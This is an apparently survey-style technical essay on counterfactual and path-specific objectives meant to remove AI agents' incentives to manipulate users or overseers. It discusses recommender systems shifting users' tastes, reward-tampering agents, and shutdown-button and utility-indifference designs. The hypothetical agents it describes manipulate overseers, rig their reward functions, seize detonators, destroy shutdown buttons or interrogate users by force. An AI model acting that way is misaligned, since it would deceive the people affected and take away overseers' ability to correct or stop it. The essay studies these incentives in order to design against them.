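The designer therefore has to specify both the reward function that scores the future and the one that the agent's future actions follow. The second kind of agent accepts corrections, but it can waste effort moving rocks into the goal area that it later has to take out. The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

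### Forecasting how the variable drifts

A frozen value becomes outdated if the variable would have changed anyway. Suppose a friend is teaching the user chess, and the lessons alone would raise the user's interest in chess from 0.4 to 0.7. An evaluation that still uses 0.4 favours the cooking article, even though the recommender did not cause the change.

The designer can instead write a rule for how the variable develops on its own, and fix the variable at the values the rule predicts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this when the designer knows how the variable tends to change. The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent could raise its score by influencing the forecast.

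Such a rule may be hard to find. If a recommender has been running for years, the records show how tastes changed while people were using it. A rule fitted to these records will treat some of the recommender's past influence as natural drift. Even with better data, it isn't obvious which changes should count as natural. An interest in chess that comes from a friend probably should, but the friend may have found chess through the same recommender.

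### Using the value under a default policy

A third option, which the report model used, is the value the variable would have had under a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, provided the designers can simulate the whole system well enough.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply this to users' tastes. Their ideal natural shift is the one that would occur if users could access and take in all content without a recommender. Nobody can collect data from such users, so the paper approximates the shift using a recommender that picks items at random.

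They tested the idea on simulated users, whose clicks become more predictable if their tastes shift in certain ways, so a recommender can get more engagement by causing those shifts. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Another's objective gave equal weight to three scores for the chosen items, based on the users' actual tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations.

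| Recommender | Score by actual tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender earned the most engagement, but the same items would have had no value or negative value to users with their original tastes. The second earned about 30% less engagement and did much better by the other two standards. It still gained something by changing tastes, because actual engagement remained part of its objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this mixed objective as a way to hedge between definitions of value. They built the simulation so that the first recommender would manipulate its users, which means the results don't show how often real recommenders do this.

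In the simulation, tastes drifted even under random recommendations, so the second and third scores used different values. The random recommender isn't neutral either, because it shows everyone a mixture of content that few people would choose, which can also change their tastes. For other systems, it may be unclear what doing nothing would mean. Carroll and colleagues assume in their analysis that an inaction policy exists, and they advise more caution about influence where one is hard to define.

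The designer must also choose when the default policy starts. Suppose the user's interest in chess started at 0.4 and would have stayed there under the default, but the system's recommendations have raised it to 0.8 as a side effect. If the default starts at deployment, the evaluation uses 0.4 and favours the cooking article, which suits the user as they would have been under the default. If the default restarts from the present at every decision, as Farquhar and colleagues propose, the evaluation uses about 0.8 and favours chess, which suits the actual user but accepts all past influence as given. The same rule let the agent in the barging example take the short way once the person was in the river.

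Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that uses every set of preferences the person could come to have, instead of fixing one. A policy qualifies only if it rates at least as highly as inaction under all of them, and the aim is to find the best policy that qualifies. This can permit influence, but influence that rates well under one set of preferences often rates worse than inaction under another. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

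### What the reward function would have become

In the default-policy approach, the fixed variable can also be the agent's reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that maximises the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy from the start. They represent this with a twin network. In the counterfactual copy, the agent follows the safe policy and the user updates the reward function in response. The agent's reward comes from applying that counterfactual reward function to the actual state of the world.

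In the rocks-and-diamonds problem, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, it can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Avoiding the user or changing the settings would not affect the reward function it is trying to maximise.

The agent may still have a reason to gather information about that reward function. This is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could interrogate the user by force. The prediction also requires that the user's updates follow the same causal mechanisms in both copies and that the agent can learn those mechanisms.

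Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, prove that the same construction works for any process by which an agent learns its reward function. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal the reward function but can't change it. To make a process uninfluenceable, we choose a default policy π₀ and define the probability of each reward function R in an environment μ as

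```
P(R | μ) = Σ_h  P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)
```

where h is a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is what the original process would learn from that history. The policy that the agent actually follows doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the result.

For example, suppose an agent has to maximise the reward described in an envelope. If the description will be written in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the instruction refers to what would have been written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

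Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its own side loses. With or without this change, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

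One test of the construction uses a grid where an agent asks its parents which career to pursue. A banker's money is worth 10, a doctor's stethoscope is worth 1, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent gives both careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to ask the mother, so its correct career is whatever she would say.

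| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its reward for the correct career | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer, and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |

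In the second case, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. It doesn't ask, because until it asks, the money counts as half of 10.

These comparisons depend partly on the default. If the default had been to ask the father, the correct career in the first case would have been doctor, and in the third case the ordinary agent would have followed the right parent. Only the second case doesn't depend on which parent the default policy asks. The construction stops the agent from choosing its own reward function, but the designer still has to choose a good default.

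The main drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the user sees the agent pushing diamonds through a flower bed and changes the reward function to forbid this. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood beside the user, and the user would have had no reason to change the reward function. The counterfactual reward function therefore doesn't include the new rule, so the agent keeps pushing diamonds through the flower bed.

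This seems a serious drawback, because people often correct an agent in response to something it has done. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the agent plans as if nobody will change the learning process and so has no reason to resist a change. If the counterfactual reward function causes trouble, the users can then replace the process with one that outputs the reward function they have actually set.

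### Assuming how a random event turns out

Another set of methods fixes the result of a future random event and leaves people's actual decisions free to affect the agent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. The explosion also depends on a random event in the detonating device, and Armstrong wants to remove the AI's reason by making it indifferent to that event.

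Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general version that they call effective disbelief. Suppose an event Z has a probability that the agent can't affect. The designer gives the agent a constant reward c if Z happens and the usual reward R otherwise. The expected reward is then

```
P(Z) · c  +  (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | Z does not happen]
```

Only the last factor depends on the agent's policy, so the agent acts as if Z were impossible, even though it still assigns Z its true probability. For example, if its reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds. The counterfactual oracle's reward has the same form, where Z is the event that no erasure occurs.

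Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Half of the guests are old enough, and two-thirds of those who look too young are in fact too young. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification. Human staff check 1% of guests at random, correct any wristband mistake, and deduct 1 point for it. The robot gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 point for each one it serves to someone without.

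Giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young is worth about 0.99 points to this robot, and withholding it is worth 0. So the robot gives wristbands to everybody in order to serve more drinks. Now suppose the reward is 0 unless the staff check the guest. The robot then acts as if they always check, and for the same guest it compares these values:

```
give:      −2/3 (penalty)  +  1/3 (drink)  =  −1/3
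withhold:  −1/3 (penalty)  +  1/3 (drink)  =   0
```

The robot withholds the wristband. But for a guest who looks old enough, giving it is worth 1/3 and withholding it is worth 0, so the robot gives it. The checks are still rare, but that no longer affects the robot's choice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply a default policy to this example. The robot gets its reward for serving a drink if the guest would have had a wristband under a policy of always asking for identification. That policy performs badly, with an expected reward of −1, but it works as a default because it reveals who is old enough. But with this default, people can't use actual wristbands to control the robot. If staff cut off a drunk adult's wristband, the robot would still have a reason to serve that guest.

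A different disadvantage of the random-event approach is that the agent has no reason to prepare for the event it ignores. The discussion *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* describes an AI that makes paperclips. It can make 1,000, after which people try to blow it up, or it can make 999, survive, and then make 2 more. An ordinary paperclip maximiser prefers the second option because it yields 1,001. The indifferent AI acts as if the explosives will fail. If it could make another 2 paperclips after a failed explosion, it would count the first option as 1,002 and choose that. The people with the explosives want this, but an agent with a constant reward during power cuts would also take no precautions against power cuts.

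A comment in the discussion *ai indifference through utility manipulation* explains why it is better to change the agent's rewards than its beliefs. An agent that really believed the event was impossible would have to make sense of having just seen it happen. Changing the rewards leaves the agent's beliefs accurate.

The method removes only the incentives that depend on the ignored event. An AI that acts as if the explosives will fail would still have a reason to stop the person with the detonator if that person could also cut its power.

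### Using the agent's own behaviour

All the options so far need a value, policy or event from outside the agent. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, takes the value from the agent's own behaviour. She credits the original idea to Chris Olah. Let A be the agent's action, B the variable whose influence it should ignore, and C the outcome, with utility U(C). The agent's behaviour is a probability distribution d over actions. To evaluate an alternative distribution d′, we do the following:

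1. Draw an action A from d, and draw B as it would be under do(A).
2. Independently draw another action A′ from d′.
3. Draw the outcome C under do(A′) and do(B), and record U(C).

The value of d′ given d is the average of U(C). The agent's behaviour d is optimal if no d′ has a higher value given d than d does. Changing d′ can't affect B in this comparison, but the optimal d has to be the best response to the values of B that d produces. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval, a 2020 method by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, in similar terms, where the default policy is the agent's own policy with a separate random draw.

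Taylor illustrates the rule with a game about a shutdown button. The agent has four actions, and B is whether someone presses the button. If nobody presses it, the utility is the number of paperclips. If someone presses it, the utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for making paperclips.

| Action | What happens to the button | Value if B is "not pressed" | Value if B is "pressed" | Value if both are equally likely |
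|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Not pressed | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

An ordinary agent takes the actual state of the button into account, so it destroys the button and gets a utility of 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying the button isn't stable. If the agent always does it, B is always "not pressed", and with B fixed at that value, making 10 paperclips is better than making 9. But if the agent always makes 10 paperclips, a human always presses the button, and with B fixed at "pressed", shutting down is better. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips is better again. Always pressing the button isn't stable either, because with B fixed at "pressed", shutting down directly earns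 10 instead of 5.

A mixture of actions can be stable. Let p be the probability that someone presses the button. Shutting down is worth 10p, and making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). At p = 0.5, both are worth 5 and the other two actions are worth less. If the agent shuts down half the time and makes paperclips the other half, p is 0.5, because making the paperclips leads a human to press the button. There is no other solution, since the agent would always shut down at any higher p and always make paperclips at any lower p. A theorem by Kakutani guarantees that at least one optimal distribution exists, although it can be hard to compute.

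The value of 5 exists only in the evaluation. When the agent actually shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, so the utility is 0. When it makes paperclips, a human presses the button, and the utility is again 0. The rule removes the reason to destroy the button, but in this game the agent gets less than it would by pressing the button itself. The evaluated and actual utilities differ because the evaluation draws B independently of the action it scores, so it can combine shutting down with a pressed button, which never happens when the agent shuts down directly. This breaks the consistency property, under which the score for the action the agent took should equal its actual score.

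Taylor also considers a game with ten steps, in which the agent can see the button and a human presses it once there are 8 paperclips. If nobody presses it, the utility is the number of paperclips, and otherwise it is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. Taylor proposes that the agent make either 7 or 8 paperclips, with equal probability, and then shut down, which gives an expected utility of 5. But this isn't stable, because the agent could get an average of 6 by making 8 paperclips and then looking at the button. If someone has pressed it, the agent shuts down for the last two steps, and if not, it makes two more paperclips.

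In a stable solution, the agent shuts down immediately with probability 4/9, and with probability 5/9 it makes paperclips until someone presses the button. Both options are then worth 50/9, or about 5.6, in the evaluation. The actual average utility is about 1.1, while an agent that destroyed the button on the first step and then made paperclips would get 9.

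## Fixing one variable when others carry the same information

Every method of clamping assumes that the designer can change one variable and leave the others as they are. This is easy in the report model, where quality and opinion have separate equations. It is harder with people, because their opinions, knowledge and habits tend to change together. A user who has watched a dozen chess videos is more interested in chess and also understands the game better. If an evaluation resets the interest to its old value, it isn't obvious whether the user keeps the better understanding.

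Farquhar and colleagues link this problem, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, to their requirement that the delicate state be stable. Armstrong and Gorman were responding to the proposal, which Everitt and colleagues also describe, to score a recommender by the clicks predicted from a frozen model of its users' original opinions. The objection has four steps:

1. "Replace the influenced opinion with the original one" has no definite meaning until someone says which other variables stay as they are. Armstrong and Gorman compare it to a partial derivative, which also depends on what else is held constant.
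2. One action often changes the opinion and other variables together. The combination of the old opinion with new values for everything else may then never occur.
3. If it never occurs, the data don't determine what users would do in it. Different predictors can fit all the data and still disagree about this case.
4. Some of these predictors use the other variables as a substitute for the opinion. An agent that relies on one of them still gains from the actions that the clamp was supposed to make unprofitable.

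### Two matches in a game

In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a matchmaking system for an online game picks an opponent for each new player and gets a reward for what the player then spends. It can raise spending by choosing a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon caused the loss, and buys it. To prevent this, the designer fixes the player's ranking of the weapons at its value before the match.

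Suppose a longsword costs 10, and a flashy sword that is no better costs 30. New players know that the two are equally good. If they lose to a longsword, they still think so and buy the longsword because it is cheaper. If they lose to the flashy sword, they overrate it and pay 30. Players learn the same thing about playing from either match, that swords are useful. If we hold their ranking of the swords fixed at "equal", the system scores 10 with either opponent, so it no longer has a reason to choose the one with the flashy sword.

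Now suppose an equally expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but players have to use it differently, and they learn some of the technique by watching their opponent.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking afterwards | Technique learned | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Equal | Sword | 10 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | 30 |
| Mace, with the ranking clamped | Equal | Mace | Never observed |

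One predictor might attribute the extra spending to the ranking, which gives 10 in the last row. Another might attribute it to the technique, which gives 30. Many others lie in between. Let r be 1 if the player ranks the mace higher and k be 1 if the player has learned mace technique. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the predictor

```
spending = 10 + 20·[ w·r + (1 − w)·k ]
```

fits both observed rows perfectly. With r clamped at 0, it gives the mace opponent a score of 10 + 20(1 − w). The longsword opponent scores 10. The system therefore prefers the mace opponent under every one of these predictors except the one with w = 1. If we train a linear model by gradient descent, starting with weights of zero, it will divide the weight equally between r and k because the two are identical in the data. The mace opponent then scores 20.

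The ranking and the technique have high mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells us a lot about the other. In this example, each completely determines the other. With the flashy sword, the technique was the same after both matches, so it could not serve as a proxy for the ranking.

### Learning from unusual players

In a real game, a few players might lose to a mace and still consider the weapons equal. Armstrong and Gorman describe a version of the clamp that would learn from them:

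```
P(clamped spending = s | opponent, original ranking = r₀)
    =  P(actual spending = s | opponent, later ranking = r₀)
```

The right-hand side is a frequency in the data, so the system can estimate it only if the data include cases with both that opponent and that later ranking. But players whose ranking stays the same after the match may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose 10 players out of 10,000 keep their original ranking, and 9 of them are such artists. The average spending of the 10 is 28, so the system would choose mace opponents for everybody. The error is using players whose ranking happened to stay the same to predict what all players would spend if their rankings were set to stay the same.

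An experiment could provide better data. After a mace match, the designer could tell a randomly chosen half of the players that the two weapons are equally good. If this restores their ranking without affecting their technique, their spending shows what happens in the missing case.

### What the absence of an incentive promises

Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive to exclude side effects, which suggests a reply to the objection. The claim is only that changing the ranking is not one of the clamped system's subgoals.

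This claim is true even with the predictor that looks only at technique. In the system's evaluation, the mace opponent scores well because the player learns to use a mace, and the clamped ranking adds nothing to that score. But the system still chooses the same opponent as it would without the clamp, and players overrate the mace just as often. Even if the changed ranking is a side effect, it is neither rare nor accidental, because the system consistently selects the action that produces it. The reply defends the theorem about incentives, but it doesn't show that the clamp protects the player.

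How serious this is depends on why players buy the mace. If they buy it because they overrate it, the predictor is wrong about the cause, and the experiment with the message would reveal the error. If they buy it because they have learned to use it, the predictor is right, the system is earning its reward in a way the designer has permitted, and better data won't change its choice. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that most interests users, given their current views, also happens to radicalise them. A recommender that chooses content only for how much it interests users would still show it to them.

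The test for an incentive also assumes that the agent's influence on one variable can vary independently of its decision's other effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes this assumption explicit in its informal version of the test. A causal model with separate equations for the ranking and the technique gives an answer, but someone still has to check whether those equations describe the players correctly.

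### Clamping the correlated variables too

A designer could also add technique to the causal graph and clamp it together with the ranking. If the clamp sets both to the values they would have after a longsword match, that pair of values occurs in the data, unlike the combination of the old ranking and the new technique.

Some useful effects also disappear from the evaluation. Suppose the system can also choose an opponent who uses a shield well. The player learns to use a shield and buys one for 5, along with a longsword for 10. The table uses the predictor that splits the credit for buying a mace equally between ranking and technique.

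| Opponent carries | Actual spending | Score with ranking clamped | Score with ranking and technique clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mace | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Longsword and shield | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Fixing both variables removes the reason to choose the mace opponent, but it also removes the reason to choose the opponent who teaches the player something worth buying.

The choice of opponent may also affect spending through other paths. For example, a strong opponent might take the new player's possessions, so that the player has to buy replacements. A predictor that can see which weapon the opponent carried could also use that in place of the ranking. The designer can clamp or remove these variables one by one, and each step leaves the system fewer ways to profit from manipulation. If every path is blocked, all opponents get the same score, and it would be simpler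 for the designer to choose them at random.

So this reply works better than the appeal to side effects if the aim is to change what the system does. But the designer has to know which variables can stand in for the ranking and be willing to give up their legitimate effects.

### When experiments are enough

Suppose the designer could run any experiment on new players, such as assigning their opponents, teaching them techniques or resetting their rankings. The results would be enough to compute the average score in a hybrid world for some causal graphs but not for others, however much data the designer collected. The theory of identification, which studies when data and assumptions determine a causal quantity, distinguishes the two cases.

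If the ranking and the technique each respond only to the opponent, and the noise terms are independent, experiments are enough to calculate the score of the mace opponent with the ranking clamped. The designer measures how often each technique occurs after a mace match and how often each ranking occurs after a longsword match. The designer then sets the ranking and the technique to each combination and measures spending. Averaging these results, weighted by the measured frequencies, gives the score.

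A problem arises when a permitted effect and a forbidden effect pass through the same variable. Suppose players can learn to block during a match. Players who can block can use a slow weapon like the mace, and the designer allows the system to profit from this. But these players also rank the mace higher, and the designer wants to exclude that effect. For simplicity, suppose the opponent affects both the ranking and the purchase only through blocking.

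```
opponent ───> blocking ──────────────> purchase
                  │                       ^
                  └───X───> ranking ──────┘
```

The X marks the arrow that the evaluation cuts. To score the mace opponent relative to the longsword opponent, we need two values of the same variable for the same player:

```
passed on to purchase:   blocking after a mace match
passed on to ranking:    blocking after a longsword match
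```

Suppose half of all players would learn to block from a mace match, and half would learn from a longsword match. A player ranks the mace higher if they can block, and buys it if they can block and rank it higher. In the hybrid world, a player therefore buys the mace only if they would have learned to block whichever match they played. The share who do depends on how much the two halves overlap.

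| Who learns to block | Learn from either match | Purchase rate in the hybrid world |
|---|---|---|
| The same players in both cases | 50% | 50% |
| Learning from one match is unrelated to learning from the other | 25% | 25% |
| Nobody who learns from one would learn from the other | 0% | 0% |

Each row is consistent with the results of every experiment, because the designer can give each new player only one first match and see what they learn from it. The player is then no longer new, so the designer can't find out what the other match would have taught them.

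### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the general condition. Take the effect of an action X on an outcome Y along a chosen set of permitted arrows. Experiments cannot determine it if some variable W, other than X, satisfies all of the following:

- a path of permitted arrows leads from X to W;
- a path of permitted arrows leads from W to Y;
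- another path leads from W to Y and contains at least one forbidden arrow.

They call W a recanting witness because it responds as if X had one value along one path and a different value along another. Their proof constructs two models that have the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. If there is no such variable and the noise terms are independent, experiments determine the effect. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) states the same condition.

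Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition in reverse, saying that experiments fail to identify the effect if and only if there is no such variable. This appears to be a misprint, because they then use an example of such a variable to explain why their own objective isn't identifiable.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know the effect of AZT on survival if painkillers affected survival as they would have without AZT. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so cutting the arrow from AZT to headaches gives the same result. We then need only the frequency of headaches without AZT and the survival rate with AZT at each headache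 level, both of which experiments can measure.

The same question about antibiotics has no such answer. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, and only the direct effect should respond to AZT. We would need to know which patients would get pneumonia both with AZT and without it.

The painkiller case follows a general pattern. Avin and colleagues show that whenever experiments can determine a path-specific effect, we can rewrite the effect so that every cut arrow starts at the action.

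Linear models are an exception. In the earlier example, where a permitted path carried 6 of 17 points, Z is a recanting witness because one equation uses its new value and another uses its old one. Pearl notes that experiments can't generally identify this effect, even with independent noise terms. But in a linear model the average outcome depends only on each variable's average, not on how the values combine in individual cases, so we can multiply the coefficients along the path and get 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. In the blocking example, the players had to satisfy two conditions at once, so the average outcome also depended on how often both conditions held together.

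A recanting witness is hard to avoid when an agent acts over several time steps. In the model that Farquhar and colleagues use, the first robust state after the action is a recanting witness because it affects both later rewards, which is permitted, and the next delicate state, which is not. For example, if an agent's report improves a project, the improvement should count towards the reward, but the overseer's opinion should develop as if the project had not improved. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can identify their objective only for effects over a single step.

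Hidden common causes can create the same conflict between two variables. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) groups variables linked by unobserved causes into districts and checks whether any district receives conflicting values of the action. In the weapons example, an unobserved taste for beautiful objects may affect both a player's ranking and their purchases, which puts the two in one district. The evaluation uses the longsword match for the ranking and the mace match for the purchases, so the district receives conflicting values. Measuring the taste would resolve the conflict, provided the match doesn't change the taste.

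### Assumptions about two worlds at once

Additional assumptions can provide an answer where experiments can't. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss two such assumptions about a recanting witness. One is that its values under the two actions are independent, which gives 25% in the blocking example. The other is that its value under one action determines its value under the other, which gives 50% if blocking is the same after both matches.

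For a skill measured on a continuous scale, the second assumption could be rank preservation, meaning that players keep their relative positions. A player at the 70th percentile of skill after a longsword match would also be at the 70th percentile after a mace match. The designer could then match the two distributions percentile by percentile to find each player's missing value.

The two assumptions generally lead to different formulas. Robins and Richardson point out that neither restricts what anyone could observe, so we can't choose between them empirically. They advise against adopting such assumptions just to get an answer.

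Even when there is no recanting witness, computing an effect from separate experiments requires an assumption about two worlds. To compute the score of the mace opponent this way, we assumed independent noise terms, which implies that a player's ranking after a longsword match is unrelated to how they would spend after a mace match with any given ranking and technique. Statisticians call this cross-world independence. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes it as impossible to verify, even in principle, without other, equally problematic assumptions.

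Robins and colleagues use their river blindness example to show how the assumption can fail in a way that experiments cannot detect. Only people in the trial have access to a clinic, and researchers decide at random which of them get the drug. People outside the trial choose for themselves whether to buy it. The hybrid world combines access to the clinic with the choice each person would have made outside the trial.

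Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people are willing to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial, the willing people buy the drug and the unwilling don't. With the clinic available, half of those who don't take the drug have poor vision. Among those who take it, 40% of the unwilling have poor vision, but none of the willing do, because they let the clinic treat them.

In the hybrid world, the willing half take the drug and see well. The unwilling half don't take it, and half of them have poor vision. The overall rate is 25%. The standard formula combines average results from the trial with the share of people who buy the drug outside it:

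```
0.5 × 20%  +  0.5 × 50%  =  35%
```

The formula is wrong because willingness affects both who buys the drug outside the trial and who benefits from the clinic inside it. This hidden variable causes no detectable bias within either setting. The drug is assigned at random in the trial, and nobody outside it can use the clinic, so willingness affects vision there only through the choice to take the drug. Researchers could assign both clinic access and the drug at random, compare all four combinations with the original data, and find no discrepancy, so they would need to think of willingness as a possible cause and add it to the model.

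### Bounds, split actions and simulators

Without cross-world independence, data can still limit the possible answers. Robins and colleagues give the narrowest possible bounds for cases where the mediator and the outcome each have two values. In the river blindness example, the overall rate of poor vision could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. If 95% of people bought the drug and the rates in the trial stayed the same, it would be between 15% and 25%.

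Bounds can be enough to choose an action. In the blocking example, the mace opponent's purchase rate in the hybrid world lies between 0% and 50%. The longsword opponent is the default, so its evaluation changes nothing and its rate is exactly 50%. If the reward is the purchase rate, the mace opponent can't do better, whatever the overlap. The bounds would not be enough to choose between the mace opponent and one whose rate is known to be 30%. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives such bounds for the harm that a treatment causes along particular paths, where researchers know the distribution of outcomes in each world but not how each person's outcomes in the different worlds are related.

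Another option is to split the action into parts so that the hybrid world can actually occur. Robins and colleagues discuss nicotine-free cigarettes, assuming that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure and that the other substances don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke these cigarettes then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but are exposed to everything else in the smoke. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can test a prediction about this combination directly.

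The game's designer could similarly create an opponent whose weapon looks like an ordinary longsword but moves like a mace. If players rank weapons by appearance and learn technique from movement, they would learn the new technique from this match and keep their old ranking. This would not solve the blocking problem, because any match that teaches players to block also changes their ranking, unless the designer finds a way to interrupt that effect too.

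Some researchers avoid the conflict by defining a different effect. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives the recanting witness a single value, the one it has under the new action. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) instead uses its value under the control action. Either choice suits many medical questions, but it changes what the game's designer is asking for. If blocking is always set to its value after the mace match, the ranking responds to it, and the system can again gain by changing the ranking. If blocking is always set to its value after the longsword match, the system gets no credit for teaching players to block.

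A simulator can calculate the original quantity exactly, because it can run each player through both matches. But the answer depends on how the simulator models talent. If it uses one talent number per player for both matches, the same players learn to block in both, and the purchase rate is 50%. If it draws a new number for each kind of match, the rate is 25%. Both simulators reproduce everything the designer could observe in the real game.

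According to Farquhar and colleagues, an inaccurate estimate of the clamped value doesn't bring back the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the error may lead the agent to choose a worse action, and the agent may still find a correlated variable that serves as a substitute.

### Where one variable ends and another begins

The designer also decides what counts as a variable. Ranking and blocking could be parts of a single variable called "attitude to the mace". The graph would then have one path, from the opponent through the attitude to the purchase, and no recanting witness. Clamping the attitude would be straightforward, but it would remove the effect of learning to block along with the effect on the ranking. Separating the two lets the designer permit one and forbid the other, but it also creates the need for two values of blocking. A more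 detailed graph can let the designer specify more precisely which effects to allow, but make the consequences of that choice harder to determine from data.

Farquhar and colleagues list this problem among the obstacles to using their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide reality into variables. For example, the designer of a report-writing agent may want to hold fixed the overseer's opinion of the agent while letting the overseer learn about the project. But an overseer who comes to believe that the agent's figures are accurate has learned something about both. If the designer counts this belief as part of the opinion, the agent gets no credit for convincing the overseer of correct figures. If the designer counts it as knowledge of the project, the agent can gain by making its figures look more reliable than they are.

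## Small differences that grow and what the counterfactual world contains

After choosing the variables, the designer must still decide what happens in the rest of the counterfactual world. Suppose an overseer read an agent's report in March, and we ask what the overseer would think of the agent in September if the report had gone unread. The overseer would have left the office a minute earlier and disturbed the air slightly differently. Small differences in the atmosphere grow, so by September the two worlds could have different storms, different news and an overseer in a different mood, for reasons unrelated to what the report said. The designer therefore has to decide whether the counterfactual September has the actual weather or weather drawn at random from what is usual for September.

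Under the default rule of a structural causal model, both worlds have the same weather if the modeller treats the weather as noise, or as a variable that isn't downstream of the report. Most modellers would make this choice without noticing, because few would think to draw an arrow from a report to a storm. Under Lewis's recipe, the weather would differ, because his imagined world follows the actual laws of nature after a small departure, and those laws would produce other storms.

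*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) points out that standard causal models, by definition, make the actual and counterfactual worlds as similar as possible. Its framework lets the modeller choose how much information the worlds share, from none to complete agreement. The framework doesn't determine which choice is correct, and experiments can't either.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

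Let X be 1 if the overseer reads the report and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if it rains on the day of the September review. U is a fair coin. Here are two models of the rain:

```
first model:    Y = X xor U     (Y is 1 when X and U differ)
second model:   Y = U
```

In the first model, reading the report always reverses the weather, while in the second it never makes any difference. But under either model, it rains in half of the cases whether we set X to 0 or to 1, so we can't distinguish the models by any experiment on X and Y.

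Suppose the overseer read the report and it rained, so X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first model, U must have been 0, so it would have stayed dry if the overseer hadn't read the report. In the second, U must have been 1, so it would have rained anyway.

A third model has two separate fair coins, one that sets the weather if the overseer reads the report and one that sets it if the overseer doesn't. When the overseer reads the report and it rains, we learn only how the first coin landed, so the chance of rain in the counterfactual world is still one half.

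| Model | Chance of rain under do(X=0) | Chance of rain under do(X=1) | After X = 1 and rain, chance of rain had X been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X xor U | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Y = U | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Separate coins | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the first model holds on some days and the second on others, the last column can take any value in between. More data wouldn't help, because each September day happens only once, with the report either read or unread.

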